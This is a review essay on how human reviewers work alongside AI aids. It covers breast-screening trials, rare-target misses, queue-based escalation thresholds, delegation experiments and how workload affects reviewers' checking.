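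Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the 76 additional cancers that radiologists found at screening in the aided group. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers in that group and 93 in the control group, a difference of only 11. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of women with cancer, yet the totals are about 420 and 355. Many of the additional cancers are probably ones that the control group's next screening round will find. Others may never have caused harm. As Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis, or deaths from breast cancer. Still, the trial is good evidence that a service can drop nearly half of its readings without missing many more cancers.

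The trial can't separate the effects of triage, visible risk scores and marks on the images, because the aided group had all three at once.

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled five non-randomised studies, including PRAIM, and found 22% higher detection with an aid. Three randomised or paired trials gave 13%, with a wide margin of error. Ciurescu and colleagues warn that confounding would produce this pattern. But MASAI, the one randomised trial, found a 29% increase, more than the 17.6% in the observational PRAIM study, so PRAIM's result doesn't look inflated by comparison.

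### Why people miss rare problems

A change in the mix of cases could also affect how well people review them, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a laboratory version of airport baggage screening, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and security officers show the effect too.

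In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers on mammograms when cancers are rare. They added 100 cases, half of them with cancer, to the ordinary work of a hospital screening service over nine months, slowly enough that the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Each test case went to one of 14 radiologists, who didn't know which cases were tests. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a session of about three hours.

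The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session, where half of the cases had cancer. In the session, all six readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the session, though that difference could be due to chance.

The radiologists had more hits and more false alarms, which suggests that they had become readier to raise an alarm, a change in criterion. Earlier experiments also point to the criterion as the main cause. The d′ calculated from the figures rose, however, from about 1.37 to 1.79, which a change in criterion alone would not produce. With only 50 cancers, that rise may be due to chance.

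The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on the answer. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made people less careful, which seems reasonable. But someone who knows they are taking a test may instead look harder, and the design can't rule that out.

The usual explanation of the effect is that people stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes many of the resulting misses as cases where the person never looked at the target. These misses differ from the older problem of vigilance, in which a watcher misses a brief signal on a radar screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that a mammogram stays in view until the reader chooses to move on.

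### Whether a richer worklist makes readers better

Triage that removes normal cases makes targets more common in the remaining cases, so the prevalence effect suggests that readers should miss a smaller share of them. It isn't clear that this benefit would be large in screening. Removing the normal-tagged scans in PRAIM would raise the share of scans with a detected cancer from 0.6% to 1.6%. Evans and colleagues compared prevalences of 1% and 50%, and they considered the increase from 0.3% to 1% in their clinic too small to matter. Their miss rates of 30% and 12% are therefore weak evidence about the effect of a change as small as the one in PRAIM.

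Triage can remove more cancers that readers would have caught than better reading of the remaining cases could recover. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* applied an aid's risk scores to 114,229 past mammograms, of which 1 in 132 showed cancer. A threshold that removed 75% of cases would raise that rate to 1 in 45 among the rest. The removed cases included 141 cancers that radiologists had caught at the time, while the remaining cases included only 66 that they had missed. On these figures, radiologists would find 75 fewer cancers overall even if triage led them to read every remaining case perfectly.

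A more cautious threshold would remove 36% of cases, including 30 cancers that radiologists had caught. To make up for that loss, radiologists would need to find about 23% of the 129 cancers they had missed in the remaining cases. Cancer prevalence in those cases would be about 1 in 90, not very different from the original 1 in 132, so expecting a 23% gain from that change alone seems optimistic. Radiologists might also benefit from having fewer cases or from knowing that the aid had selected them, though that knowledge could also lead them to recall more healthy women.

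The framework paper, published in February 2026, treats the size of this gain as a critical unknown. It calls for an experiment in which radiologists read without the aid and then with it at several thresholds. Simulations can't measure the gain. Sossavi and colleagues found that triage designs kept detection practically level with standard reading (a ratio of 1.02) and cut recalls by 11%. But most of the studies they pooled set their thresholds to preserve detection and reused decisions that radiologists had made on the full mix of cases.

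MASAI comes closer to a live test, because its designers wanted readers to respond to prevalence. They showed radiologists the risk scores to create what Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias", meaning fewer false alarms among low-risk scans and fewer misses among high-risk ones. The results are consistent with that aim, but they would also be consistent with the aid's marks simply helping radiologists see more.

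A drawback of labelling cases without removing them is that it creates a stream of work in which targets are extremely rare, such as the tab of normal-tagged scans in PRAIM. Radiologists found cancer in 0.13 per 1,000 normal-tagged scans in the aided group and 0.23 per 1,000 in the unaided group. The difference is consistent with the label making people search less, but the comparison is based on only 45 cancers, and the radiologists had chosen which scans to read with the aid. A "normal" tag on a scan with cancer is also wrong advice, which can mislead a reader however rare or common cancer is.

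An aid can also lower the share of real positives among the cases that reach a later stage of review. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026) studied 15,356 German women whose scans had two human readings and an independent score from an aid. Any scan with the top score went to the consensus conference, even if both radiologists had thought it normal. The conference's caseload rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and the share with cancer fell from 7.5% to 5.1%. The 861 additional cases contained ten cancers, or 1 in 86. The service found more cancers, but its most expensive reviewers spent more of their time on healthy women.

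The same dilution happens when people check the output of an aid that is usually right, because the mistakes they are looking for become rarer as the aid improves. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of errors when half of all drafts contain one, and 40% when only 1% do, the same fourfold increase as in the baggage experiment. Out of 1,000 drafts, the reviewer misses 50 errors in the first case and 4 in the second. Far fewer errors get through with the better aid, but the reviewer now catches only 60% of them instead of 90%. An organisation that tested its reviewers on a batch full of planted errors would therefore overestimate the share of errors they catch in daily work. These experiments involved searching images, so the size of the effect may differ for people reading text or code.

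Researchers have had little success in removing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, which included making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped people find more of the rare targets was mixing in short bursts of cases where targets were common and telling people how they had done. This also increased false alarms.

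## Who or what decides which cases go to a person

The screening studies used risk scores to decide how many radiologists read a scan, but someone had to choose the score at which that number changed. The simplest choice is a fixed escalation threshold, which can work well as long as case arrivals, staffing and the aid's reliability stay the same.

### What goes wrong with a fixed threshold

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) illustrates the problem with figures for an imaginary content-moderation service. Ten posts arrive per minute, and an AI aid gives each one a risk score between 0 and 1, with most scores near the low end. Five reviewers each handle 1.2 posts a minute, so the team can handle 6 (the paper gives 7.5, apparently by mistake). If the aid decides a post with score s without human review, the average loss from its errors is 50s². During periods when the aid is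 unreliable, this doubles to 100s².

With these figures, a fixed threshold of 0.3 sends 42% of posts to people, or 4.2 posts a minute, for a utilisation of 0.70. If arrivals rise to 15 a minute, the same threshold sends 6.3 posts a minute and the backlog grows by about 18 an hour. If arrivals stay at 10 but two of the five reviewers are off sick, the backlog grows by about 36 an hour.

A manager would soon notice either problem. A period when the aid is unreliable is harder to spot, because the threshold still sends 42% of posts to people. The queue looks normal even though the cost of the aid's errors doubles from 10.4 to 20.8 per minute.

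### A threshold that moves with the backlog and the aid's reliability

Wang and Rachev's solution is to put a price on the reviewers' time. A case should go to a person when

E(s) ≥ F + D

where E(s) is the expected cost of letting the aid decide, F is the direct cost of a review (2 in their example), and D is the cost of the delay that one more case causes for the others. D is the part that a fixed threshold leaves out. Without it, a review is worthwhile whenever 50s² is at least 2, which gives a threshold of 0.2. That would send 6.6 posts a minute to a team that can handle 6. Each review would be worth its fee, but the queue would grow without limit.

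The threshold of 0.3 is right when D is 2.5. As the backlog grows, each additional case delays more people and D rises. If D reaches 6, the right threshold rises to 0.4 and only 23% of posts go to a person. Wang and Rachev prove that the best threshold never falls as the backlog grows if the penalty for delay rises at least in proportion to the queue. With a higher threshold, the service accepts more errors on medium-risk cases so that reviewers can reach high-risk ones sooner.

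An unreliable aid can instead lower the threshold. If D is still 6 but the loss from errors rises to 100s², the threshold drops from 0.4 to 0.28 and the share of posts that people review doubles to 46%. But D may also rise if the aid is likely to stay unreliable, because many more cases will soon need a person and each place in the queue becomes more valuable. The threshold is certain to fall only if the added loss from errors outweighs this expected crowding.

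Wang and Rachev's proof requires that condition to hold at every risk score, including scores near zero, where an unreliable aid adds almost no cost. Their cost figures probably don't meet it, although the threshold still fell in their simulation. Lowering the threshold in a bad spell is therefore sensible for high-stakes work, but it isn't a general rule.

Moving the threshold cannot make up for a team that is too small. Suppose the service will accept an average error cost of no more than about 1.04 per post, which is what a threshold of 0.3 gives when the aid is reliable. In an unreliable spell, staying within that limit takes a threshold of about 0.24, which sends 56% of posts to people. The five reviewers can then cope with:

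- 14.3 arrivals a minute if the aid is always reliable
- 13.4 if it is unreliable a fifth of the time, as in the simulation
- 10.6 if it is always unreliable.

Beyond these rates, either the queue grows indefinitely or the service exceeds its error limit. Wang and Rachev prove this for the general case. Because the boundary depends on long-run averages, short overloads are manageable. At 12 arrivals a minute, 6.8 posts a minute go to people during an unreliable spell and a backlog forms, but the team clears it when the rate falls back to 5.

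The simulation is much less convincing than the proofs. Wang and Rachev report an average cost of 58.37 for the best fixed threshold, 27.00 for a threshold that responds only to the backlog, and 26.05 for one that also responds to reliability. But the average queue under the fixed threshold was only 0.22 cases, so it must have sent almost no cases to people. With the same inputs, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would cost about 23 per minute (12.5 for errors, 8.4 for reviews and 2.2 for delay), which is less than the supposedly optimal policy costs. Something seems to be wrong with the comparison, so the reported saving of 55% is not good evidence of how much a moving threshold saves.

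The approach also requires someone to know when the aid has become unreliable. Wang and Rachev suggest statistical tests on the incoming data. But in their model, when the aid becomes unreliable, the mix of scores stays the same and only the meaning of each score changes, so a test on the scores would not detect the change. The service would have to check some of the aid's decisions against the right answers.

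### Weighing each case against the backlog of similar ones

The delay cost D is hard to calculate because it depends on everything that may happen later. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) use the number of similar cases already waiting as a stand-in. They study a social media platform, where people can review only a tiny fraction of posts. In spring 2023, Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month.

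The platform sorts posts into types, such as posts that contain a certain word. Posts of the same type differ in how harmful they are, and only a reviewer can find out how harmful a particular one is. Without a review, the aid makes the better guess for the type as a whole and either keeps all its posts or removes them all. The avoidable loss is the average loss from the posts for which that guess is wrong. A new post goes to a person when

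weight × avoidable loss ≥ number of posts of the same type already waiting.

If the weight is 10 and the avoidable loss is 0.8, the left side is 8, so the post goes to a person if eight or fewer similar posts are waiting. Otherwise, the aid's decision stands. The weight sets how much delay the platform will tolerate to avoid errors.

In the paper, the avoidable loss covers a post's whole lifetime on the platform, so it is large and the weight is well below 1. One simulation has two types of post, each with a lifetime of 500 periods. Posts of the first type are usually harmless, while posts of the second type are about as likely to be harmful as harmless. With the weight that Lykouris and Weng recommend, about 0.03, a post of the first type goes to a person only if at most one similar post is waiting. For the second type, the limit is five.

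A common practice is to review the posts whose average harm is closest to the borderline, but this can waste reviewers' time. Suppose half the posts of one type have a harm of +0.1 and half have −0.1. Their average is exactly on the borderline, but a wrong guess does little damage, and the avoidable loss is 0.05 per post. In another type, a tenth of the posts have a harm of +5 and the rest −1. The average is −0.4, so the aid keeps them all, and the avoidable loss is 0.5 per post. Reviewing a post of the second type does ten times as much good on average, even though the type's average harm is further from the borderline.

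Lykouris and Weng measure a policy by its "regret", which is its average loss minus that of an idealised planner with the same review capacity. They compare the two extremes using an example in which one post arrives per period and the reviewer finishes one every two periods on average. The planner has half the posts reviewed. A policy that uses only the aid has none reviewed, so its regret is half of a post's avoidable loss. If every post is sent to people, the queue keeps growing and posts reach the end of their lives before anyone looks at them, so the regret is at least a sixth of a post's avoidable loss.

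In this example, the regret from using only people or only the aid grows in proportion to how long posts stay up. Under the backlog rule, regret grows at most with the square root of that lifetime. If posts last 100 times longer, regret rises 100-fold with only people or only the aid, while the upper limit on regret under the backlog rule rises tenfold. Lykouris and Weng also show that no fixed rule of this general kind can do better than square-root growth.

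These are worst-case results, so they don't imply that a people-only service does badly when it has enough people to review everything promptly. The guarantee also weakens as the number of types grows, because counting only identical cases then understates the queue. A later version of the rule counts all waiting posts that take about the same time to review.

### Learning only from the cases that people see

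The analysis so far assumes that the platform knows the avoidable loss for each type of case. In practice, the platform has to estimate it from past reviews, and the aid's choices determine which cases get reviewed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If the aid wrongly treats a type of case as safe and closes every example without review, reviewers never see the cases that would reveal the mistake.

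A standard remedy is optimism, where the platform assumes that the avoidable loss for a poorly understood type is as high as the data allow, which makes review more likely. Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail completely. In their example, 50% of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. Text posts stay up much longer, so a mistake on one does more harm, and more of them enter the review queue. Reviewers always work on the type with the longer queue, so they never reach a video. The platform's estimate of the harm from videos stays at its starting value of zero, and it leaves them all up. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, reviewers saw no videos.

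The correction is to reserve a review slot for learning. A case qualifies if there is not yet enough data to tell whether its type is harmful on average. Only one such case may wait at a time, and reviewers take it before anything else. In the same simulation, this was enough for the platform to recognise early that videos were harmful. Other cases lose little review time, because the number of reserved reviews grows with the logarithm of time.

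Using fewer reviews this way depends on each type staying the same. Once the platform is confident about a type, it stops reserving reviews for it, so it could miss the kind of later change that Wang and Rachev worry about. A service whose aid may become less reliable would probably do better to keep sending people a small random sample of the cases that the aid would otherwise close. Both papers also assume that reviewers are always right.

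### Learning about the aid and the reviewers at the same time

Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, a paper from July 2026, add a second unknown, which is how quickly people handle each type of case. They have customer support in mind. Each request can go to a chatbot first, at a cost, and a person deals with whatever the chatbot doesn't resolve. The policy, called UCB-DPP, uses the chatbot when

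urgency × estimated chatbot success rate × number of similar requests waiting ≥ V

where V sets how much the service cares about the chatbot's cost. The person works on the type with the highest product of urgency, number waiting and estimated speed. The policy uses optimistic estimates of both the success rate and the speed, and updates them as results come in.

In the paper's simulation, one person handles five types of request and, without the chatbot, would have about 2.5 times as much work as they could handle. Using the chatbot for everything would cut the workload to about 68% of capacity, but at the highest cost. UCB-DPP uses it for only some requests. Montanari and colleagues prove that the algorithm's total excess cost, or regret, grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of requests, so the average excess cost per request shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes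 that, with enough use of the chatbot, the service has some spare capacity for every type of request.

Montanari and colleagues guarantee only that the backlog grows more slowly than time, which they call stability, so it can still grow without limit as the planning period gets longer. They set V to the square root of the number of requests, so V is 100 for 10,000 requests. With the true success rates from the simulation, the chatbot would start helping with the type of request it handles second best only when 54 of that type were waiting, and with the type it handles worst only when 445 were waiting. A service that promises quick answers would need a much smaller V and would pay more for the chatbot.

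The policy also relies on finding out immediately whether the chatbot succeeded. That is reasonable when a customer who still needs help can say so, but when an aid wrongly approves an insurance claim, nothing immediately reveals the error. Most review work would still need the reserved slots or random checks.

In Lin and Zhang's model, the kinds of work an automated judge should screen first can depend on whether human reviewers or AI workers are scarce. If reviewers are scarce, the judge should start with the kinds on which it is strict, because little bad output then reaches people. If AI workers are scarce, it should start with the kinds on which it is lenient, because it then sends less good work back to be redone.

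### When people choose what to delegate

All of these rules leave the choice to a formula, but many workplaces let the reviewer decide when to use the aid. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues compared the two arrangements in a series of online experiments, reported in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019) and later published as *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022).

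The task was to classify 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals by choosing one of ten labels for each. In the first experiment, 449 people recruited online earned five cents for each correct answer. Some worked alone. Others could delegate any image to an image classifier. They knew the classifier's overall accuracy but not its answer for that image. In a third arrangement, the classifier delegated an image to a person whenever its confidence in its best answer fell below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

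| Arrangement | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People choose what to delegate | 74.0% |
| Aid alone | 77.0% |
| Aid chooses what to delegate | 87.0% |
| Perfect choice with hindsight | 89.9% |

Letting people choose which cases to handle themselves improved accuracy by about two percentage points, which could be chance, and they were still less accurate than the aid working alone. When the aid chose which cases went to a person, the pair was ten percentage points more accurate than the aid alone. Only three of the 146 people in that arrangement performed poorly enough to make the pair less accurate than the aid alone.

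People and the aid had similar information. Each had some indication of its own chance of being right on a given image, but only the other's average accuracy. The aid's estimates of its own chances were much better than people's. Its average confidence was 76.9%, and it got 77 of the 100 images right. People delegated fairly sensibly among the easier images, but among the hard ones their choices were unrelated to difficulty.

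A second experiment, with 453 people, tested whether participants lacked a good strategy or disliked using the aid. Participants given no instructions delegated 13% of images and reached 74.8% accuracy. When Fügener and colleagues advised them to delegate every image they weren't certain about, they delegated 34% and reached 76.7%. When the software enforced this rule using participants' own certainty ratings, accuracy was 77.5%, about the same as the aid alone. Participants were evidently willing to delegate, and did so more often when they felt less sure.

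Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack "metaknowledge", meaning an accurate sense of what they know. The results for hard images fit that conclusion, but people's certainty was still somewhat informative. In the group without instructions, people were right on 87% of the images they kept and felt certain about, and on 43% of those they kept but gave the lowest certainty rating.

Part of the explanation may also be that people and the aid did poorly on some of the same images. If people in the enforced group were also right on 87% of the images they kept, the aid must have been right on only about 59% of those it received, well below its usual 77%. The true figure may be higher, because some people seem to have overstated their certainty to keep images. Still, before handing over a difficult case, a reviewer needs to know whether it is also difficult for the aid.

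The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) describes research in which people with a better understanding of AI delegated in line with their own assessments. That would not have been enough here, because these participants already followed their assessments, which were often wrong.

Showing people the correct answer after each image didn't help in a third experiment. Accuracy was 54.4% with feedback and 53.4% without it. But both groups did far worse than people in the earlier experiments, which suggests that many weren't trying very hard, so this is weak evidence against feedback.

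A fourth experiment used blurrier images, which cut the aid's accuracy to 54%. Sending images to a person when the aid's confidence was below 50% raised overall accuracy to about 63%, compared with 48% for people alone. The aid's confidence scores were therefore still useful on images harder than those it was trained on, at least when blur made them harder.

Letting the aid choose which cases go to a person probably works less well in practice than it did in the experiments. Participants classified all 100 images, and Fügener and colleagues afterwards used their answers for the images that the aid would have delegated, so nobody in this arrangement received a stream of difficult images. There was also no queue, so the aid could delegate as often as its rule required. The participants were not trained reviewers and the classifier was old, so the exact percentages would be different today.

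The two arrangements also affect the queue differently. A person who chooses what to delegate has to look at every case first, so delegating a case saves only the time it would have taken after that first look. If the aid chooses, the cases it keeps never reach a person. The aid can also raise the threshold for sending a case to a person when many cases are waiting, an adjustment that an individual reviewer would find hard to judge.

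### Setting goals and limits instead of choosing cases

People can keep control without judging each case. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed an interface called Playbook, modeled on how a sports team calls plays. The operator picks a play, such as searching an area with several drones, and the automation works out any steps the operator hasn't specified. An operator with little time can call the play by name, and one with more time or particular concerns can add as many goals, limits and details as they like.

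Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated game of capture the flag, in which one person supervised a team of up to eight robots. Operators could give the robots automated plays, direct them by hand from point to point, or mix the two. Results were generally better when operators could mix the two methods than when they were restricted to one. These results are only indirect evidence about people who review cases, because the operators were controlling robots in a game.

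In a claims department, a similar instruction might be to close claims under $200 unless the claimant is new, send a random 2% to a person anyway, and raise the limit to $300 if more than 100 claims are waiting. The supervisor who writes it needs to know what errors cost, how much work the team can handle, and roughly how the aid performs on small claims. They don't need to judge how likely the aid is to be right about a particular claim, which people did badly in Fügener and colleagues' experiments. The random 2% would help the supervisor estimate how the aid performs on small claims and notice if it got worse.

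## How workload changes a reviewer's speed and thoroughness

Reviewers speed up, slow down and skip checks as their workload changes, but the queueing results so far assume that their average time per case stays the same. Workload can mean how busy a reviewer has recently been or how many cases are waiting. The two can differ, since a reviewer just back from a week's holiday may have a full queue.

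### Why nonstop work can finish fewer cases

Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, study the effect of having been busy. They describe a person's state by a number x between 0 and 1, a running average of how much of the recent past the person spent working. (This x has nothing to do with the share of cases delegated.) It changes according to

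dx/dt = (b − x)/τ

where b is 1 while the person is working and 0 while they are idle, and τ sets how quickly the past fades. During work x climbs towards 1, and during rest it falls towards 0. If τ is one hour, half an hour of rest takes x from 0.80 to 0.49.

A case takes time S(x) if the reviewer is in state x when it starts. Savla and Frazzoli have in mind a U-shaped curve: people are slow when they have had little to do, fastest when they have been moderately busy, and slow again when overworked. Cases arrive at regular intervals, and a controller may delay them but must eventually release every one to the reviewer.

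Savla and Frazzoli prove that a simple rule lets the reviewer sustain the highest possible arrival rate without the backlog growing forever. The rule is to release the next case only when x is at or below a fixed threshold. To prove this, they take any long schedule that starts and ends with the reviewer in the same state and rearrange it into cycles of one case each. Each cycle contains some work and enough rest to return the reviewer to the state in which the cycle began. No schedule can handle cases faster than one that repeats the shortest such cycle, which the threshold rule does when cases are waiting.

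As an invented example of the effect's size, suppose τ is much longer than a single case and S(x) is 2.8 + 10(x − 0.6)² minutes. Then x is close to the share of time the reviewer spends working, and the reviewer finishes about x/S(x) cases per minute.

| Share of time working | Minutes per case | Cases per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 15.0 |
| 1.0 | 4.4 | 13.6 |

A reviewer who works 48 minutes of each hour finishes more cases than one who never rests. Resting takes up 20% of the working time but shortens each case by 27%. The reviewer is fastest at a workload of 0.6, but the best threshold is 0.8, because resting enough to stay at 0.6 would lose more time than the extra speed saves. Savla and Frazzoli show that the best threshold is always in the range where a higher workload makes each case take longer.

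Rest helps only if nonstop work slows people down enough. In this simplified version, giving up the last 1% of working time has to shorten each case by more than 1%. Savla and Frazzoli assume the curve is steep enough, which they consider reasonable for people at very high utilisation.

With the same numbers, a temporary backlog can become permanent. At 14 arrivals an hour, a fresh reviewer keeps up by working about 66% of the time. If an outage leaves a very large backlog and the reviewer works through it without a pause, each case soon takes 4.4 minutes. The reviewer then finishes 13.6 cases an hour while 14 arrive, so the backlog starts growing again. Enforced pauses would let the same person clear it. At this arrival rate, any threshold between about 0.67 and 0.96 would work.

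### When delegation leaves too little to do

The left side of the U matters when an aid takes over most of the work. If the reviewer in the example goes from 15 cases an hour to 3, x settles at about 0.21 and each case takes 4.3 minutes, almost as long as under nonstop work. Delegating 80% of the cases therefore saves only 73% of the working time. The queue remains stable because the reviewer has plenty of spare time, but a manager who timed cases before the aid was introduced would underestimate how long the remaining ones take, even if they were no harder than before.

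An underloaded reviewer needs more work, so holding cases back can't help, but giving the work to fewer people might. Suppose five reviewers each get 3 cases an hour. If two of them split all 15 cases, each would be working 40% of the time and a case would take 3.2 minutes again.

The model counts any time away from the queue as rest, but most reviewers do something else in the gaps. An hour of meetings might keep a claims assessor alert, or it might tire them as much as an hour of claims would. How to schedule people whose review work has shrunk depends heavily on which effect occurs, and a single utilisation figure can't show that.

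### How good the evidence for the U shape is

Savla and Frazzoli offer two kinds of support for the U-shaped curve. One is a 2008 experiment they ran with two colleagues, in which the service times of people supervising vehicles followed such a curve. The 2009 paper reports only the curve's shape, not how much people slowed down at either end.

The Yerkes–Dodson law holds that performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then gets worse. It comes from a 1908 experiment in which Robert Yerkes and John Dodson gave mice electric shocks for entering the wrong one of two boxes. The mice learned fastest with medium-strength shocks when the boxes were hard to tell apart, but stronger shocks worked better when the boxes were easy to tell apart. The experiment measured how fast mice learn under threat, which is very different from how fast a trained person does familiar work.

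The models also use the share of time spent working in place of arousal. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (Jog, La and colleagues, 2019) describes this share as a simple but relevant measure of mental workload. However, an hour of reviewing holiday photographs counts the same as an hour of reviewing violent videos, although content moderators would not consider the two equivalent.

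The two sides of the U need separate evidence. The argument for rest relies only on the right side, where people slow down when overworked, while the concern that delegation slows reviewers relies on the left, where they have too little work. Gupta and Srivastava (2022), in *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues*, mention other models in which performance steadily worsens as utilisation rises. The argument for rest is safer because, in those models, an underloaded reviewer performs best and the concern about delegation no longer applies.

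Field studies have mostly looked at how people respond to the number of cases waiting. *What's in a Queue?* (Kagan, 2026) reviews this research, which goes back to a 1954 study of toll booths. The most common finding is that people work faster when the system is busier, though some studies find that they slow down again under very high loads. This U-shaped pattern isn't strong evidence for Savla and Frazzoli's version, because a toll collector may hurry in response to the line of cars, and would perhaps do so whether or not the previous hour had been quiet.

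The best-known effect of having too little happen is reduced accuracy. In experiments for the Royal Air Force in the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge relied on it when she argued that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display on which very little happens for much more than half an hour.

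The vigilance decrement is most relevant to someone who supervises an aid that decides cases alone, and it seems to matter less when each case waits for the reviewer's decision. In a large English breast screening trial published in 2016, the two readers of some batches read them in opposite orders, so that any loss of attention late in the batch would affect different women. Among more than a million women, the cancer detection rate was practically the same as when both readers used the same order. Either the readers' attention didn't fade much within a batch, or the fading led to few missed cancers.

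### When to work quickly and when to work carefully

The models so far let the person choose only when to start the next case. Gupta and Srivastava also let the person choose how carefully to do it. Their operator, who might be screening luggage at an airport, can work at normal or high "fidelity", rest, or skip a case. Careful work earns a larger reward, but it takes longer and is more tiring. In the paper's numerical illustration, the operator's mental state moves towards overload at a rate of 1.1 during careful work and 0.6 during normal work. As in Savla and Frazzoli's model, the operator works fastest when this state is at a middle level.

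Every waiting case costs c per unit of time. If a piece of work takes a time t, its immediate net value is

reward − c·q·E[t] − (cλ/2)·E[t²]

where q is the number of cases in the queue at the start and E means the average. The second term is the cost of making those cases wait, and the third is the cost of the new cases that arrive in the meantime.

Suppose careful work always takes four minutes and quick work two, careful work earns 12 more points, and each waiting case loses 1 point a minute. If a case arrives every five minutes on average, then with q cases in the queue, careful work loses an extra 2q + 1.2 points to waiting. Careful work is therefore better only when five or fewer cases are in the queue.

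This calculation covers only the present case. Gupta and Srivastava's full solution also includes later effects, such as slower work once the operator gets tired. They find that working carefully isn't always best, and that the right choice depends on both the queue and the operator's mental state. Under certain conditions, each mental state has a set of queue lengths at which the operator should switch ways of working.

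A rule like this is hard to apply because somebody has to know the operator's mental state. Gupta and Srivastava suggest measuring it with brain waves or eye tracking, and they assume that the measurement is perfect and that the operator follows the system's advice. Few claims departments will want to monitor their reviewers this way. Queue length is much easier to observe, so a workplace could probably use a rule based on that alone.

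It may be better to skip some cases than to rush all of them. In *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues*, Srivastava, Carli and colleagues (2010) assume that as a reviewer spends longer on a case, accuracy stays low at first, then rises steeply and levels off in an S-shaped curve. Under this assumption, a reviewer with a fixed amount of time for a set of identical cases does best by dividing it equally among some of them and skipping the rest.

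For example, let the chance of a correct decision after t minutes be 1/(1 + e^(5−t)). A reviewer with ten cases and half an hour could spend three minutes on each and would get about 1.2 of them right. The reviewer would get about 3.7 right by spending seven and a half minutes on each of four cases and ignoring the other six. Similarly, as the penalty for delay rises, the best time per case shrinks to a critical length and then drops abruptly to zero, because a very short look is almost useless.

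That conclusion depends on the S shape. If the first seconds of a review are the most productive, the best amount of time to spend on each case shrinks smoothly to zero as delay becomes more harmful. A reviewer may notice a missing signature on a claim form at a glance, but might have to read for ten minutes before having any chance of seeing a subtle bug.

### Which drafts are worth checking

Bartolucci and Vivo's checking curve has diminishing returns and no such slow start. Their reviewer has a queue of drafts written by an aid and can tell at a glance roughly how risky each one is. A routine request may look safe, while vague citations or a missing calculation may be a warning sign.

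Let π be the probability that a draft contains an error, judged from this first glance. After r hours of checking, the probability that an error remains is πe^(−κr), where κ is again the reviewer's speed at finding errors. An error that escapes causes a loss K. An hour of the reviewer's time costs θ, because other cases have to wait while the reviewer is checking this one. The reviewer chooses r to make the total cost as small as possible:

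θr + Kπe^(−κr)

At the start, checking costs θ per hour and reduces the expected loss by κKπ per hour. If κKπ is no more than θ, even the first minute isn't worthwhile. The reviewer therefore checks a draft only if

π > θ/(κK)

and passes it unread otherwise. The threshold rises when time is more expensive, and falls when errors do more damage or the reviewer is better at finding them.

The reviewer checks each draft above the threshold until the benefit of further checking falls to θ, which takes r = (1/κ)·ln(κKπ/θ) hours. The remaining probability of an error then equals the threshold, whatever the initial risk was. With a higher threshold, more drafts therefore pass through unread, and more errors remain in the drafts the reviewer does read.

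The waiting-time formula gives a θ that depends on how long the checks are, since longer checks raise utilisation and make everyone else wait longer. But θ also determines the length of the checks, so Bartolucci and Vivo look for a θ that produces checks for which the formula gives the same θ. In their example, κ is 2 per hour, K is 2, and a case arrives every 80 minutes on average. They compare an ordinary mix of drafts with a riskier one.

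| | Ordinary mix | Riskier mix |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewer time, θ | 0.426 | 1.316 |
| Risk above which a draft gets checked | 0.106 | 0.329 |
| Utilisation | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Average wait (hours) | 0.75 | 1.76 |

The arrival rate is the same in both columns. Riskier drafts need more checking and cause more corrections, so the queue gets longer and each minute spent on one draft delays more of the others. A draft with a 30% chance of an error gets a 31-minute check in the ordinary mix and none in the riskier one. For a draft with a 50% chance, the check shrinks from 46 minutes to 13.

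Reviewers therefore check less thoroughly when there is more to find, even if they are neither lazy nor too trusting. Bartolucci and Vivo expect the problem to be worst where busy periods also bring difficult cases, such as the end of a financial quarter. Several values of θ can fit the same workload. Bartolucci and Vivo use the lowest, so a real team could end up with a longer queue and even less checking than the example suggests.

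The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the effect. Bartolucci and Vivo multiply the waiting cost by the arrival rate to get a cost per hour, then compare that with a loss per case. In their example, this understates the cost of reviewer time at any given level of congestion.

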